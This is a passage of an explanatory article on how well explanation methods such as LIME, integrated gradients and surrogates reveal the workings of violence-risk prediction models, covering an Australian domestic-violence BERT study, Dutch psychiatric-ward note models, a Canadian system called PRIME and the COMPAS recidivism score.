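- Hands-on: physical harm, from grabbing and spitting to homicide.
- Hands-off: threats, stalking, damage to property and other non-physical abuse.
- ADVO breach: breaking an apprehended domestic violence order, which a court issues to protect someone. This class also took in intimidation and harassment.

Each network read up to three consecutive events involving the same accused person and predicted the classes of that person's next event. The researchers trained the networks on 147,030 of these sequences and tested them on 42,479 whose final event happened in 2015 or later. They left out people with only one recorded event, so the networks predict what kind of event comes next, not whether there will be one.

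The health data may have given the networks some information from the future. The researchers linked each event to diagnoses from up to a year before or after it, so if the next offence followed within months, the inputs could include a diagnosis made after that offence. The effect was probably small because only about 4 per cent of the data had such diagnoses.

For confidentiality reasons, the researchers could no longer access the officers' own accounts, so they gave BERT a rough substitute text made by joining the fixed fields, the extracted details and the diagnoses.

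### Accuracy against the simplest rule

The researchers compared BERT with a basic neural network, three recurrent networks and naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. The table shows the results from training a separate model for each class. The study's published error figures imply the share of test events in each class, which equals the accuracy of always predicting that class.

| Class | Always predicting it (% correct) | BERT (% correct) | Best other network (% correct) | BERT's AUC |
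| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-on | 63.7 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 0.65 |
| Hands-off | 60.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 0.57 |
| ADVO breach | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 0.66 |

BERT was about two percentage points more accurate than the rule for hands-on offences and no more accurate for hands-off offences. Measured by AUC, it ranked cases somewhat better than chance. Naive Bayes was right less than half the time, so beating it proves little. The study did not include logistic regression, which had matched or beaten networks in several of the studies described earlier.

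In tests with two of the other networks, adding the extracted details and the diagnoses to the fixed fields raised the best AUC only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.613. The researchers did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

Their published example is a prediction about a person with two earlier events. BERT gave a 79 per cent probability that the next event would be hands-on, and it was. The explanation listed ten influential words, including "weapon" (with a weight of 4 per cent), "household", "metro" and "developmental".

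### How LIME finds its words

The explanation came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced this method to explain one prediction at a time. LIME fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, that imitates the network near a single case. A global surrogate would imitate the network on every case.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard procedure for text.

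1. Make thousands of altered copies of the text, 5,000 by default. For each copy, pick a random number of words, from one to all of them, and delete that many at random. If a word appears more than once, delete every occurrence.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's probability from which words are present, so that copies with larger weights count for more.
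5. Report the words with the largest coefficients.

If the text has d different words and a copy lacks s of them, the copy's weight is

exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 0.125 )

For a text of 100 different words, a copy that lacks 10 has a weight of 0.98, a copy that lacks 50 has a weight of 0.50, and a copy that lacks 90 has a weight of 0.02. The fit then minimises the weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ weight of copy × (network's probability − linear model's prediction)²

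The average copy lacks about half the words, so many copies are not very close to the original. For a text of 100 words, the chance that a copy lacks only "weapon" is 1 in 10,000, so a run of 5,000 copies would probably not include one. LIME therefore estimates the effect of "weapon" almost entirely from copies that lack other words too.

### A straight line through the example network

The small network from the first section shows what a linear surrogate can miss. Its logit is 1 for a man who has a previous violent arrest (x1) and is under 25 (x2), and −3 for everyone else. Probation (x3) makes no difference. A line fitted to all eight cases with equal weights is

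logit ≈ −4 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 0·x3

The line correctly gives probation no weight and explains two thirds of the variance in the logits. But it wrongly adds 2 for an arrest even if the man is over 25, and 2 for being young even if he has no arrests.

Giving more weight to nearby cases may not solve this. Suppose the analyst wants to explain the score of a man with all three features. The table compares the equal-weight line with one that divides a case's weight by four for each missing feature, and one that uses only the man himself and the three cases that lack exactly one feature.

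| | Network | Equal weights | Weight divided by 4 per missing feature | At most one feature missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit with arrest and under 25 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Logit with only one of the two | −3 | −2 | −2.36 | −3 |
| Logit with neither | −3 | −4 | −5.56 | −7 |
| Coefficient of each factor | none | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |

The closer the line stays to this man, the better it predicts how his score would change if the analyst deleted his arrest. The last line predicts the drop of 4 logits exactly, but it makes the worst prediction for a man with neither factor. It implies that one factor alone would raise that man's score by 4 logits. A linear model can describe the effect of removing a factor from this man's file, but readers can easily mistake that for the effect of adding the factor to someone else's.

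*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a theoretical analysis of LIME, suggests treating the surrogate's error as a hint of how reliable its interpretation is. In this example, the last line has no error on the four cases used to fit it. A low error is therefore evidence of reliability only for cases like those used in the fit.

These calculations use logits to keep the arithmetic simple, but LIME normally fits probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that coefficients fitted to logits are further removed from the model's final decision. If the line were fitted to probabilities with equal weights, it would assign an arrest 34 percentage points, although deleting the arrest from this man's file lowers his predicted probability by 68 points.

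### What an officer could conclude

The 79 per cent is the network's estimate that the next event, if police record one, will count as hands-on, not the chance that the accused person will be violent again. About 64 per cent of the test events were hands-on, so this case is only moderately above average. The researchers did not report calibration, so readers cannot tell whether 79 in 100 such cases are hands-on. The hands-on class covers everything from spitting to homicide, so the score does not measure how badly someone might be hurt.

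The 4 per cent means that, in LIME's linear model, a text containing "weapon" scores about 4 percentage points higher than the same text without the word. It is not the chance that the person will use a weapon. The officer could not be sure that an earlier event involved a weapon either, because two of the abuse types in the data refer to "a weapon or object". LIME also deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so the weight doesn't show which of the two earlier events mattered.

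Karystianis and colleagues took the small weight as a sign that the score did not depend heavily on one or two words, but a word can have a small weight even when deleting it would change the score a lot. Suppose a network gives 79 per cent if a text contains all of five particular words, including "weapon", and 20 per cent if any of them is missing. If an analyst deletes each word from half the copies at random and fits a linear model to the scores, weighting the copies equally, each of the five words gets a coefficient of 59 × (1/2)⁴, or about 4 percentage points. Yet deleting only "weapon" from the original text would lower the score by 59 points. LIME samples and weights the copies differently, which would change the coefficient, but it could still be far smaller than the effect of deleting the word.

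The officer could reasonably use the explanation as a reason to check the record. If the word "weapon" came from a mistaken entry, someone should correct it and run the network again. Comparing the two scores would also show how much this person's score depended on the word, which the 4 per cent figure does not measure.

### Changes from run to run

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can give different weights. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists instability among the method's main problems and notes that a user cannot tell whether the instability comes from the explanation or the model. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) reports that LIME remains popular despite this.

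Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the problem on BERT and two related networks. They varied only the number of altered copies, from 1,000 to 7,000. The resulting explanations differed from those made with the default 5,000 copies by an average of 18 per cent for tweets, 16 per cent for descriptions of medical symptoms and 28.5 per cent for film reviews, the longest texts. The differences were largest with few copies. Changing the number of copies isn't quite the same as repeating an identical run, but the copies are random in both cases.

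They also replaced unimportant words with near-synonyms. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh place in the explanation, while the predicted diagnosis stayed the same. Part of such a change may reflect a real difference in how the network processes the new wording. In the Australian study, software had already turned the officers' wording into standard categories, so differences in officers' writing styles should matter less.

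How unstable the explanations appear depends on the similarity measure. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* that several common measures exaggerate the instability. One pair of explanations had a similarity of 0.75 by one measure and 0.10 by another. The 2023 percentages are therefore stronger evidence that explanations vary than of how much they vary.

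More copies reduce the random variation. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that with enough copies the coefficients settle near fixed values. But the number of copies their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of different words, so doubling the words multiplies the required copies by 512. In practice, far fewer may be enough.

LIME's coefficients can be stable across repeated runs and still depend on arbitrary settings. In one experiment, the word "came" had a negative coefficient when LIME gave much weight only to copies very similar to the original text, and a positive one at the default setting. Repeating LIME at the default setting would not have revealed this change of sign.

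### Texts unlike anything in training

A text with half its words missing may look like nothing the network saw in training, so the network's response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary texts. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". The researchers used 150 short texts to test explanations of BERT networks on three tasks: judging the tone of film reviews, detecting hateful or offensive posts, and detecting ungrammatical sentences. People had marked the words that justified the correct label, and the researchers measured how often an explanation ranked a marked word above an unmarked one.

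| Explanation method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

LIME-LLM, the researchers' own method, uses a large language model to fill the gaps with other words, so that every altered text reads naturally. The researchers blame LIME's poor results on its broken texts, but these are unlikely to be the whole reason. Random noise would bring LIME's results towards 0.50, but a result of 0.26 means that LIME systematically ranked the marked words low. This could partly reflect how the researchers treated positive and negative weights.

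Like the comparison with experts in Belém, this comparison tests whether explanations agree with people, not whether they are faithful to the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language networks, treats accuracy about the model and usefulness to people as separate goals that need separate tests.

Broken grammar may matter less for the police network, because its training texts were strings of categories and many real records don't mention a weapon. But LIME deletes single words rather than whole entries, so it could turn "a weapon or object" into "a or object", which no record contained.

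### Testing whether the highlighted words drive the score

One direct test of faithfulness is to delete all the highlighted words at once and see how far the score falls. An analyst should compare this fall with the effect of deleting the same number of random words, because deleting any words can change the score. Another test is to keep only the highlighted words and check whether the score stays high.

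The example network shows why both tests are useful. For the man with all three features, deleting the arrest lowers his logit from 1 to −3, so the arrest passes the deletion test. But keeping only the arrest also gives a logit of −3, so it fails the other test. The arrest and his age together pass both tests. This confirms that LIME picked the right features, but not that its coefficients of 2 and 2 correctly describe how they combine.

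Deleting words one at a time can miss important ones, just as shuffling overlapping survey questions one at a time can. If either "punching" or "kicking" is enough for a high score, deleting one from a report that contains both leaves the score high. LIME can detect both words because some of its copies of the report lack both. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared LIME with a method that removes one word at a time.

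That comparison used logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any product review, so the researchers knew which words a correct explanation should contain. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that LIME gives sensible explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. Neither result shows that LIME works on BERT. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a prediction may have no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even near that case.

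LIME can still help people find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier (not a neural network) that sorted online messages about atheism and Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The classifier was only 57 per cent accurate on web pages from other sources. Its accuracy on those pages rose to 69 per cent after the researchers removed many of the words that would not carry over to new texts and retrained it.

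"Metro" may be a similar warning sign in the police data. It might come from the name of a place or a police district, in which case the network could be using local differences in how police record events. Karystianis and colleagues suggest that experts examine such words and that removing cases with irrelevant highlights could improve the network. But removing those cases could hide the network's reliance on "metro" without ending it. It would be better to remove the word from every record, retrain the network and test it on events from a district not used in training.

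## Predicting assaults on Dutch psychiatric wards from clinical notes

Testing a text model on records from another place can show whether it relies on local wording, and Dutch researchers have done this with psychiatric notes. Their work began at the University Medical Center Utrecht, where staff must report every violent incident. *Comparing Deep Learning and Classical Machine Learning Approaches* (Menger, Scheepers and Spruit, 2018) tested neural networks and simpler models on 2,521 admissions to six psychiatric units. The models used notes that doctors and nurses had written by the end of the day of admission to predict whether a violent incident involving the patient would follow within 30 days. These incidents included verbal aggression as well as assaults.

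### How a note becomes a list of numbers

The simplest method gives each term its own input, which is 1 if the term appears in the notes and 0 if it does not. The Utrecht researchers used the 1,000 most frequent terms, each up to three words long. It is easy to see what each input means, but the method discards most of the word order and treats "angry" and "furious" as unrelated.

A word or a whole document can instead be represented by a vector, a list of numbers learned by a small neural network. In one common version, the network predicts a missing word from the document's vector and the vectors of a few neighbouring words. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce prediction errors, so documents with similar wording end up with similar vectors. The Utrecht vectors had 320 numbers each.

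No position in this list has a fixed meaning. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and two training runs on the same notes produced these versions:

| Note | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slept well | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Threatened a nurse | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Shouted at staff | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |

The second version is the first rotated around (0, 0), so the distances between the notes are the same in both. The last two notes, for example, are about 3.2 apart in each. A support vector machine, one of the simpler models, can score a new case by its distances from training cases, and each patient's score would then be the same with either version. A neural network could also give the same scores with either version, using different weights in its first layer. But the first number for the shouting note is 4 in one version and 0 in the other, and which version training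 produces depends on the random starting values, so a high first number has no fixed meaning.

Gordon's prison network was easier to interpret in this respect because its inputs, such as age or marital status, had meanings. Document vectors are hard to interpret even before they reach the first hidden layer. An attribution method could correctly assign a tenth of a patient's score to the 212th number in the vector, but a nurse would learn nothing from that.

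In *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes*, Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2020) ranked the inputs of a random forest trained on notes from Utrecht. Five numbers from the document vectors, the patient's age and the length of the notes most often ranked near the top. LIME can estimate how words affect a prediction by deleting them from the notes and recalculating the vector for each altered copy, but this doesn't reveal what the numbers in the vector mean.

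### What the vectors add to accuracy

The 2018 study combined six kinds of model with four ways of representing text. The table gives the AUCs for three of the four.

| Model | Terms present or absent | Word vectors | Document vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network | 0.771 | 0.654 | 0.788 |
| Convolutional network | 0.729 | 0.684 | 0.763 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.727 | 0.751 | 0.745 |
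| Support vector machine | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Decision tree | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.665 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.686 | 0.700 | 0.692 |

The best result came from a recurrent network with document vectors, but the same kind of network did almost as well with readable terms. The difference of 0.017 is slightly less than the standard deviation of either result across the five test groups, and the best result of 24 combinations is probably partly due to luck. But document vectors beat terms in five of the six models, so they probably have a small, real advantage.

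In *Machine Learning for Violence Risk Assessment Using Dutch Clinical Notes*, Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2021) tested a much larger network, BERTje (a Dutch version of BERT), on 4,280 ward stays in Utrecht. It did worse than support vector machines and random forests, with an AUC of about 0.66 compared with 0.78 to 0.79. BERTje can take in at most 512 words or pieces of words, but the notes for one stay averaged nearly 1,500 words, so the researchers had to cut or summarise them. Only 425 of the stays had a violent outcome, which may also be too few to train such a large network.

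### Topics that people can read

The Utrecht researchers also tried replacing the vectors with topics. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and a topic model treats every note as a mixture of topics:

P(word in note) = Σ_k P(word | topic k) × P(topic k | note)

Suppose "angry" makes up 5 per cent of the words in one topic and 0.1 per cent in another. If a note is 30 per cent the first topic and 70 per cent the second, the expected share of "angry" is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 1.57 per cent. The algorithm starts with only the notes and infers topics and mixtures that would make their wording likely. Each note's topic shares then become the inputs for predicting assaults.

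In the 2020 study, a random forest that used 25 topics and the hospital's structured data had an AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.782 when document vectors replaced the topics. But models based on topics and on vectors did not always flag the same patients. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. If each had flagged a quarter of the patients, they would have classified roughly 14 in every 100 differently. Topics can therefore replace vectors without a loss of accuracy, but they don't explain the vector model's scores.

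In *Topic Modeling for Interpretable Text Classification From EHRs*, Rijcken, Kaymak and colleagues (2022) compared 17 ways of building topics. They trained 3,210 topic models, most with between 5 and 100 topics, and used logistic regression to predict violence from each. The regression's coefficients show which topics raise the predicted risk. The best AUC was just under 0.8, almost the same as the best earlier results in Utrecht.

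With so many models, asking people to judge the topics was impractical. The researchers instead calculated an interpretability score by multiplying coherence by diversity. Coherence measures whether the top words in a topic tend to occur near each other, and builds on this formula for two words a and b:

log( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) ÷ −log P(a and b)

Suppose "verbal" and "threatening" each occur in 10 per cent of short passages and occur together in 5 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1 per cent. The formula gives log 5 / log 20, or 0.54, on a scale where unrelated words score 0 and words that always occur together score 1. Diversity is the share of distinct words among the top words of all topics. If 25 topics have 20 top words each and 300 of those 500 words are distinct, diversity is 0.6.

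Across all the models, Rijcken and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and accuracy. They found this puzzling because the predictor worked just as well when the words in a topic didn't belong together, which left it unclear what information the predictor was using. The most accurate version also used complete topics, in which every word in the vocabulary has some probability, so someone who saw only the top 20 words would miss part of what the predictor used.

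The researchers acknowledge that the score may also not match what people find readable. If nurses fill in a form with the same headings for every patient, the headings always occur together, so they would make a highly coherent topic that describes the form rather than the patients.

### The patient, the staff or the ward

A word in a clinical note can predict violence because it describes the patient's state, because it records a judgement staff have already made, or because of how staff on one ward write their notes. *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) lists the terms most strongly associated with later violence at a hospital in Utrecht and another in the Rotterdam area. Some describe behaviour, such as "angry" and "threatening". "Emergency medication" and "seclusion room" probably record what staff did, and "danger aggression"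 looks like a risk assessment. "Colleague", "office" and "Mr wanted" are harder to classify.

The list of terms describes the records rather than the model. The researchers compiled it separately from their predictor, a support vector machine. This is not a neural network, but its inputs were document vectors produced by one. The researchers called the combination a black box and wrote that the terms do not directly explain how it behaves. They considered it a strength that the notes contain clinical judgement, but a model that reproduces staff's worries could be accurate and still give staff little new information.

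"Door" was among the top five terms in Utrecht. Mosteiro and colleagues later found that many notes describe patients hitting objects without harming anyone, and suggested that this might explain the term's ranking. The word might also come from conversations at the door of the nurses' office.

Inspecting the model cannot show why a word predicts violence. Suppose a model gives a high score whenever "offered" appears. Staff may offer sedatives to patients who are already agitated, or to patients who worry them for reasons they haven't written down. Or the most violent ward may use a form that contains the word. Each of these could produce the same training data and therefore the same model. SHAP, LIME and a complete reading of the weights would give the same explanation in every case, because they use only the model and its inputs. Researchers would need further data to tell the possibilities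 apart.

| If "offered" predicts violence only because of | It should stop predicting violence among |
| --- | --- |
| The patient's agitation | Patients whom an independent observer rated equally agitated |
| Staff's worry | Patients whom staff rated equally dangerous |
| The ward's form | Patients on the same ward |

In the 2018 data, the share of admissions with violence ranged from 3.6 per cent on one adult unit to 34.5 per cent on a closed unit for children. Based on the figures for all six units, ranking patients only by their unit would give an AUC of about 0.66. A text model could recognise a child's notes from words such as "school". In 2019, Menger and colleagues left out the ward for developmental disorders because of its patients' ages and the nature of the violence there. The AUC in Utrecht was still 0.797, so recognising children is unlikely to be the main explanation for the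 model's performance. A separate AUC for each ward would show how much the other differences between wards contribute.

The record of who was violent also depends on what staff report. In 2021, Mosteiro and colleagues searched the notes from the weeks after admission for words such as "kick" and "hit". Of the 3,855 stays without a reported incident, 1,663 had notes containing at least one of these words. Most of the notes they then read did not describe violent incidents, but some clearly did. Practitioners had different standards for what counted as a violent incident. The length of the notes was one of the most important inputs in the researchers' random forest. If staff who write more also report more incidents, longer notes will predict reported violence even when the patients are no more violent.

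### Moving the models to another hospital

Menger and colleagues trained one model in Utrecht and another in Rotterdam, then tested each at the other site. Each model predicted violent incidents in the first four weeks of admission, excluding the first 24 hours.

| Tested in | Trained in | AUC | Violent admissions found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 97 of 290 | 188 |
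| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.722 | 72 of 290 | 217 |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 83 of 247 | 159 |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.643 | 33 of 247 | 213 |

The exchanged models found 25 and 13 per cent of the violent admissions. Watts and colleagues list a sensitivity of more than 92 per cent for each in their review, because they swapped sensitivity, the share of violent cases found, with specificity, the share of nonviolent cases left unflagged.

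Both exchanged models were significantly less accurate than the local ones, so some of what each had learned did not carry over to the other hospital. Nobody could have found this out by reading highlighted words in Utrecht. The loss of accuracy has several possible causes. Rotterdam's patients were 12 years older on average, more of them were men (64 per cent, compared with 48), and they more often had substance-related disorders. For example, a word could describe the same behaviour in both hospitals but be a weaker sign of violence among older patients.

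The hospitals' vocabularies differed too. Only four of the top 20 terms appeared on both lists: "aggressive", "aggression", "walks" and "walked". Utrecht's list had "colleague" where Rotterdam's had "staff". Researchers could test how much the wording affects accuracy by replacing Rotterdam's terms with their Utrecht equivalents and rerunning the Utrecht model. If its accuracy recovered, the difference in wording had caused the drop. They could also limit the comparison to patients of similar age, sex and diagnosis.

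The Rotterdam model still reached an AUC of 0.722 in Utrecht, so its accuracy cannot come entirely from habits peculiar to Rotterdam. It could still come entirely from staff judgement, because nurses in both cities may write "aggressive" about patients who worry them. External validation would also fail to reveal a bias in incident reports if both hospitals had it.

Menger and colleagues saw the results as a reason for hospitals to train their own models. Local training improves accuracy, but it also lets a model rely on local note-taking habits, so a new form on the ward could change the scores without any change in the patients. Several hospitals could instead train a shared model without pooling their notes, which is called federated learning. A habit found at only one hospital should have less influence on such a model. Borger, Mosteiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this approach in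 *Federated Learning for Violence Incident Prediction in a Simulated Cross-institutional Psychiatric Setting*.

### Later models and their explanations

*Deep learning models can predict violence and threats against healthcare providers* describes an American project in which a neural network used clinical notes to predict violence three days ahead. The network had an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violent cases found, of 0.75. A psychiatry team who read the same documents scored 0.5. To help people understand the risk factors, the researchers trained a separate network to label them in the notes. The labels can help a clinician find the relevant passages, but the network that predicts violence may not have used those passages.

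*Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, a recurrent network built at a Canadian psychiatric hospital. It uses structured records, such as diagnoses, sleep and past incidents, to predict adverse events in the next 24 hours, including violence, self-harm and suicide attempts. On data from 2024, its AUC was 0.83 or 0.81 (the article gives both), and it predicted 30 per cent of the events. The hospital's existing checklist had an AUC of 0.61, but it is meant to predict only aggression.

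The researchers used integrated gradients to rank PRIME's 40 inputs. Length of stay and past incidents ranked highest among the clinical history variables, and heterosexual orientation and male sex ranked highest among the demographic ones. The ranking hardly changed over 100 random resamples of the test data, with a correlation of 0.99, but this cannot show whether retraining PRIME would change it.

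Race had a comparatively small influence in this ranking, yet PRIME found only 16 per cent of the events among Black patients, compared with 38 per cent among white patients. The test data included just 73 Black patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Attributions measure how much each input changes the score, so an input such as race can have little influence even if the model makes many more mistakes for one group. Checking for bias therefore requires comparing errors between groups as well as ranking inputs. In Utrecht, Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues calculated fairness measures for a model that predicts who will receive benzodiazepines, and found that gender played an unexpected role (*Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, 2022).

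### What clinicians do with the explanations

There is little evidence on how clinicians use explanations of ward-violence scores, partly because few have had the chance. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that no mental health service currently uses a machine-learning alert system of this kind. In the 2019 Dutch study, a focus group of practitioners, data analysts and patient representatives discussed a researcher's presentation of the method and responded positively, but they did not use the scores to make decisions about patients.

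Research on general hospitals gives some idea of what clinicians want from predictive systems. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes interviews with nurses and prescribers about a system that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Their trust depended on whether they found the system understandable, competent and fair to different groups, on the evidence for it, and on whether they could act on its predictions. One physician wanted studies of whether such a system was racist or classist.

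An explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. A nurse may find "aggressive" a convincing reason for a high score even if the word came from an old note about someone else. A trial could test this by giving clinicians scores, some of them based on deliberately mistaken entries. Half of the clinicians would also see explanations, and the trial would measure which group caught more of the mistakes.

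PRIME's developers plan to pilot it as a tool that flags high-risk patients. Because the model predicts self-harm and violence together, a nurse won't be able to tell from the flag alone whether the danger is to the patient or to staff.

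## COMPAS and the case for models that can be read directly

The Dutch researchers could run their own models on any notes they chose. Outside researchers cannot do this with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) because the company that owns it, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. COMPAS is a risk score that some American courts consult, for example when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It has separate scales for general and violent reoffending. Northpointe calculates the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported that race is not one of the questions and that Northpointe called its exact calculations proprietary.

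COMPAS is not known to be a neural network. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe it as the product of years of sociological research rather than of modern machine learning. According to Northpointe's documentation, the violence scale is a weighted sum:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

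Each of the last three terms is a subscale, a number calculated from the answers to several questions. The software then converts the raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in a local population. If the documentation is correct, COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and publishing the weights and subscale rules would show why a score is high. A defendant challenged this secrecy in the Loomis case in Wisconsin.

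### How ProPublica inferred an effect of race

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched the 2013 and 2014 COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to their criminal records. It then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant's violence score was medium or high (5 to 10) rather than low (1 to 4). Its inputs were race, sex, age group, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person committed a violent offence in the next two years.

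In ProPublica's logistic regression on 4,020 defendants, being Black added 0.659 to the log-odds of getting a higher violence score. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 77 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score, and said the test had "isolated the effect of race".

The 77 per cent figure applies to only one kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior crimes and no later violence, the regression gives a logit of −2.243, or a 9.6 per cent chance of a higher score. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the logit is 0.659 higher and the chance is 17.0 per cent, a relative increase of 77 per cent. Being under 25 adds 3.146 to the logit. At that age, with everything else the same, being Black raises the chance from 71 to 83 per cent, a relative increase of only 16 per cent.

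### Why Rudin and colleagues reject the inference

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's regression modeled the effect of age incorrectly. Younger people get much higher COMPAS scores, and the median age in Broward County was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If a regression leaves out part of the effect of age, that part can appear as an effect of race.

Suppose a secret formula rates everyone under 30 as high risk and everyone else as low risk, and that among defendants aged 25 to 45, 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants are under 30. A regression that uses race and this age bracket, but not exact age, would show that Black defendants in the bracket are twice as likely to be rated high risk, even though the formula doesn't use race.

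Rudin and colleagues estimated how COMPAS actually depends on age by looking at the lowest raw scores at each age. In the documented formula, only the two age terms lower the score, so the lowest score at a given age should belong to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who gets no points on the subscales. Such a person's age and age at first arrest are the same, so these lowest scores should fall linearly with age.

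The scores instead followed a curve. For the violence scale, the researchers fitted the curve with four straight line segments, using data from 92 people. Each year of age lowers the raw score by 0.205 up to the age of about 22, by 0.070 up to about 35, by 0.040 up to about 48, and by 0.025 after that. A year of age therefore lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50.

The regression that ProPublica published uses three age groups, although Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. The groups create a similar problem, because the regression gives everyone from 25 to 45 the same age effect. On the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old has a raw score about 0.42 higher than a 33-year-old, and the regression cannot attribute that difference to age.

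The researchers then subtracted the age curve from the violence scores and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history and the other available data. They used four kinds of model, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error by only 2 to 3 per cent. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

A weak dependence could still matter. If two equally large groups differed by about 0.2 points in raw score, other things being equal, including group membership would reduce the error by about this much. On the reconstructed curve, 0.2 points is the effect of about three years of age at 30. The questions on education and work could produce such a gap, and the researchers' data included none of them. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check their reconstruction.

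ProPublica's regression is easier to defend as a comparison between groups than as a reconstruction of the COMPAS formula, because it includes violence committed after the assessment, which COMPAS could not have used. As a comparison, it tests whether Black and white defendants with similar records and similar later behaviour got similar scores. The coarse age groups weaken the comparison too, because people in the same group may differ in age.

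### Unequal error rates

ProPublica's journalists treated medium and high violence scores as predictions of violence and counted how often the scores were wrong for each group, so their findings on errors do not depend on the regression.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committed a violent offence within two years | 443 of 3,178 (14%) | 206 of 2,265 (9%) |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not | 38% | 18% |
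| Rated low, among those who did | 38% | 63% |
| Committed a violent offence, among those rated medium or high | 21% | 17% |

Among defendants with no later violent offence on record, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. This comparison uses only counts of scores and outcomes, so it holds whether or not the regression modelled age correctly, but it doesn't show what caused the difference.

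Part of it follows from the different base rates. If b is the base rate, c is the share of alarms that are correct, and t is the share of violent people whom the score identifies, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − c)/c × t

If 20 per cent of alarms were correct in both groups and the score identified 60 per cent of the violent people in each, the base rates in the table would still give a false positive rate of 39 per cent for Black defendants and 24 per cent for white defendants. A score that makes mistakes cannot have the same values for both groups on all three measures when their base rates differ. The base rates come from arrests and charges, so they may reflect differences in policing.

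Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its rate of missed reoffenders was about 10 points higher for white defendants. ProPublica found gaps of 21 and 20 points in COMPAS's predictions of general reoffending. A rule that uses only age can therefore produce about half of the disparity. Rudin and colleagues also cite a simple model based on age and the number of prior crimes whose error rates were as unequal as those of COMPAS.

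The disparity can still do harm, because a person wrongly rated as dangerous may stay in jail whether the formula used race, age or past arrests. But anyone trying to reduce the disparity would need to know which inputs produce it, and the error rates don't show that.

### What a surrogate shows about the original model

A whole-model surrogate is a simple model, such as a short regression or decision tree, trained to predict a complex model's scores rather than who becomes violent. An analyst fits it to the scores from many cases, then checks on new cases how often the two models agree. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same inputs.

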